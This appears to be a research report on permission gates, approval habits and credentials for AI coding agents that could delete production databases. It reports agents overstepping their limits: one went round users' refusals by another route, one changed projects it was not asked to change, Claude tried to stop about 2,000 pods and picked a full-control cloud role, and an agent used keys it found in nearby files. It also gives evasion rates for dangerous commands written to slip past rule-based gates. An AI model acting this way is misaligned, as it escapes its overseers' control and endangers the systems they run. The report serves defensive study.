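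In one test, He and Yu deliberately used an overly permissive policy. It approved a harmful action, and the gateway carried it out, just as their earlier broker would carry out a wrongly approved deletion.

Actions approved separately can also cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs at least two of them. Two agents each get permission to take a different machine out of service. Either change would be safe alone, but together they cause an outage. Each permission has its own allowance, so KedgeFlow would not refuse the second one. He and Yu leave this problem to future work.

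### Rules that have to interpret commands

KedgeFlow's tests involved one kind of action with two parameters, which a program can easily compare with an approval. A coding agent can write any shell command, so a program has to work out what the command will do.

Jing also tested a gate of this harder kind, which used fixed rules and accepted both shell commands and requests in a fixed format. It allowed 30.8% of 117 dangerous commands written to evade such rules. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, reduced this to 7.7%, but the combination also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks. The 7.7% figure comes from a simulated sandbox. A test of 66 commands in the real sandbox gave almost the same rate, 7.6%, though different commands got through.

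The tests uncovered four defects in the gate's code, none of which Jing had found by reviewing the design. One made the gate refuse requests it should have allowed. This looked like extra safety in the overall figures, so a team that tests only whether its gate blocks dangerous commands could miss the same defect.

### The same mistakes under each method

This table applies the three methods to the shop. The entries are expectations based on how each method works, not test results.

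| Situation | Instruction to the agent | Classifier gate | Fixed rules with a named approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent names orders-prod by mistake | Little help, because the agent doesn't notice the mistake | Probably blocks the deletion, because the engineer named orders-staging | Block the deletion |
| The engineer writes only "clean up staging" | The agent may ask or may guess | May misjudge the engineer's consent | Block the deletion until someone approves a named target |
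| The agent repeats a deletion after a lost reply | The agent may retry anyway | May allow it, because the engineer did ask for the deletion | Block the repeat |
| Another team has started using orders-staging | Helps only if the agent checks who uses the database | Probably allows the deletion | Allow the deletion |

Fixed rules do best here, but they need the most preparation, because someone has to define each permitted action and approve each target. Doing this for the hundreds of commands an agent runs while it writes and tests code would be too slow. The shop could require named approvals for production deletions and let the classifier review the rest. Jing suggests a similar division, in which a model judges context but can't overrule the fixed rules, but hasn't tested it yet.

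## Usage data, interviews and surveys from working teams

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see and reject 39% of task plans, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

The approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands get through. Suppose the shop's engineers answer 1,000 prompts in a month, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and reject 30. The approval rate is 97% whether the rejections include all 10 dangerous commands or none of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve by reflex. In its experiment, 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, which supports that suspicion.

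*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic. If that is comparable with the later figure of 97%, the rejection rate has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or agents may now propose fewer commands that users would object to.

### Why people reject task plans

Many of the rejected plans may have been harmless. Suppose an engineer rejects the agent's plan to remove orders-staging this afternoon because a colleague needs the database until Friday. She has read the plan and made a sensible decision, but the plan wasn't dangerous. She could reject 39% of plans for reasons like this and still approve the one that leads to orders-prod being deleted.

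Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. The answers suggest that developers mostly correct how an agent does the work, although the question covered interventions in general and risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings.

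Anthropic doesn't publish users' reasons for rejecting plans. There also seems to be no published rejection rate for infrastructure plans, which would be more useful to a team considering a plan gate.

### Allow rules and sessions without prompts

The 97% covers only the prompts that appear. A user can write an allow rule, which lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking, or switch to a mode that bypasses permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some of those sessions may run in isolated environments where an agent can do little harm, but Grigorev had turned off his prompts when Claude Code began applying a plan to production.

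As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes orders-prod through AWS.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who has written a rule has written a very broad one. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users have written a very broad one. Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

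*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study of public code repositories by researchers at the software company Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University, found far fewer broad rules. Of 2,660 agent setups on GitHub, 67 (2.5%) had settings that gave broad permission to run commands. Among the 533 setups that had a settings file or a related type of file, the share was 12.6%. The study also counted interpreter rules, so a stricter definition doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that people publish different rules from the ones they keep on their own laptops. A team that checks only its shared repository could therefore miss most of its broad rules.

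Even specialists can misread a rule. Kapner and colleagues first counted as findings rules that allow any use of `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them or run other commands. They removed 62 findings after learning that Claude Code still prompts the user for approval before those dangerous uses.

In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so that the classifier can review those commands. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who leaves auto mode to review a production change herself might not expect this. If she has an old rule that allows Python, the agent can run a Python script without prompting her, so she should delete the rule first.

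These figures predate 14 August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Fewer users probably see routine prompts now.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

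Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This fits the experiment with testers, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. In this invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes:

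| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 250 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6 | 6 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Auto mode may look much safer only because the pipeline flagged more sessions that were harmless in that mode. Anthropic doesn't give the actual counts, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

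Users also chose their own mode. Developers working on production systems may have kept manual approval because they were nervous, and those building something new may have tried auto mode. The manual-approval group would then have had more chances to damage production. The bias could also run the other way, because people may give an agent longer tasks in auto mode, and longer sessions offer more opportunities for harm.

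The model that graded the sessions had to determine what the user had asked for, which is also where Anthropic's classifier makes many of its mistakes. If the grader makes similar mistakes, it will miss some of the harmful actions that the classifier allowed, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

Anthropic describes a few actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In one session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic selected these examples and doesn't say how many similar actions got past the classifier.

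### What developers approve without a close look

Wu and colleagues recruited their 203 developers in August and September 2026 through social media, personal referrals and the research platform Prolific. They discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents finished too quickly. They asked the developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review.

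64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. The shares for running destructive commands and changing production configuration fell within that range.

Careful code reviewers did only slightly better than the others, at 61% against 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve infrastructure changes and destructive commands without scrutiny. They may just be more careful people, or having something concrete to inspect may help. The second explanation would favour infrastructure plans, since a plan is a kind of diff for cloud resources.

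Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve carelessly run into more problems. Either way, teams can't count on a story like PocketOS to change their engineers' habits.

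How much freedom developers gave their agents also depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. If the shop lets each engineer choose the settings, how well orders-prod is protected may depend on who is working that day.

These habits are self-reported. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be reasonable. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, and only 38% of respondents worked on projects involving production systems.

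### Reversibility, habit and the scope of the task

Salerno and colleagues looked at how practitioners decide what to allow. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents, between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same patterns. The 107 who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure, answered the questions about them:

| Answer | Share of 107 |
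|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow actions in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less likely to allow the deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow actions that don't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Never allow administrator ("root") access | 56.1% |
| Never allow deletion | 23.4% |

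The interviews suggest that people worry more about whether they can undo a deletion than about the deletion itself. One interviewee's agent had once asked to delete the whole C drive. That interviewee prefers to do any justified deletion personally, and relies on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34 of 175 answers about what would justify more freedom for agents mentioned ways to limit or reverse mistakes.

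This is a sensible way to judge risk, but it only works if people know what they can recover. Someone used to restoring files with Git may not realise that AWS can delete a database's automated backups along with the database, as Grigorev discovered. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. At the shop, a prompt could warn that a request to delete orders-staging skips the final snapshot.

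A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another described having a deadline in three hours and no time to read anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants. An engineer who has approved 20 deletions of test servers may have been comfortable with all of them or merely in a hurry, and neither is a reason to stop asking her about deletions.

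An agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Refusing a request at a prompt blocks one command, so an engineer who wants to protect orders-prod has to limit the credential as well.

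Almost half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. This is consistent with the 97% approval rate, since a careful reader would also approve requests that are fine. But people may overestimate how carefully they read, and the respondents were volunteers interested enough in agents to answer.

### Willingness to let agents change production

*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports that 101 Microsoft developers who answered questions about infrastructure and operations wanted AI to take over tedious work, but not to change production or deploy anything without a person's approval. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 65% of participants wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

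Surveys by companies that sell infrastructure tools differ on how many practitioners trust agents to change production. Firefly's *The Agentic Era Widened IaC's Maturity Gap* (2026) reports that 34% would trust agents to make autonomous production changes, even with guardrails. Pulumi's *State of Agentic Infrastructure* reports that 63% trust agents to make production changes. The word "autonomous" may account for much of the difference, because someone can trust an agent to make a change that a person has approved. Pulumi's respondents were more cautious in practice, with only 12% letting AI monitoring fix problems entirely by itself and 31% letting it do so after approval.

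A survey by another vendor, Spacelift, points to much weaker review. *Survey Surfaces Rise in IT Incidents Attributable to AI Coding Tools* reports that 33% of infrastructure teams would apply AI-generated Terraform code to production without any review, and another 43% would review it only minimally. Spacelift sells tools for governing such changes and uses the combined 76% to promote them. These are teams' statements about what they would do, and a team that skips the code might still read the infrastructure plan. Even so, the survey suggests that requiring plan approval would add a step that many teams lack.

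### Standing keys

Independent measurements show that long-lived keys are common where agents connect to other services. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were running. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program access without giving it their password.

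Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records. The scan couldn't cover servers inside company networks, and it measured how clients prove who they are but not what they are allowed to delete once connected.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a search of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked. An agent that searches the files around it, as the one at PocketOS did, could use such a key as easily as an attacker.

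Companies also rarely replace the keys they give to software. *2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) presents a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The survey's sponsors had no part in its design or analysis. It covered more than 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. Only 8% of organisations replaced more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59% replaced fewer than half. These credentials include those for ordinary software as well as agents. A key replaced every 90 days still lasts more than 2,000 times as long as a default one-hour AWS session.

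A survey about agents by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, found that 44% of organisations used or planned to use fixed API keys for them, and 43% usernames and passwords. The survey covered 285 professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for it and helped write the questions. Strata says on its website that 44% "use" such keys, without mentioning that the figure includes organisations that only planned to.

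### Shared accounts and excess permissions

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a second survey, of 228 professionals in January 2026. Agents used shared service accounts in 43% of organisations and acted under a person's identity in 31%. Only 36% gave agents their own identities, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Organisations could choose several answers because many use different methods for different agents.

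Of the respondents, 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need. This survey also had a commercial sponsor, Aembit, which sells access management for agents and co-wrote the questionnaire. The result is plausible, since researchers have found excess privileges in automated GitHub workflows, but it reflects respondents' general impressions, not a count of permissions.

The same survey found that 85% of organisations used agents in production environments, but that could include organisations whose agents only answer customers' emails. The more relevant findings are that 41% ran agents for infrastructure or IT operations and 44% had agents that worked with cloud infrastructure. These figures don't show how many agents could delete a production database with the credentials they have.

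Excessive permissions may also be associated with more security incidents. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) describes interviews with 205 security and platform leaders in December 2025. Companies that gave AI systems excessive permissions had 4.5 times as many incidents as those that didn't. Teleport, whose report this was, sells tools for controlling such access. Companies that use AI more heavily might both grant more permissions and have more incidents. Leaders might also be more likely to call their company's permissions excessive just after an incident.

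Shared accounts make it harder to stop an agent. In the Aembit survey, 49% of organisations said they would disable an agent's identity or revoke its tokens, which also cuts off anyone who shares the account. Only 33% could change an agent's access policies in real time.

They also make alerts harder to write. In the same survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If the shop's agent uses an engineer's credentials, CloudTrail records the agent's deletions under her identity, and an alert can't easily single out the agent. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, although 57.9% of those who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions wanted a lasting record.
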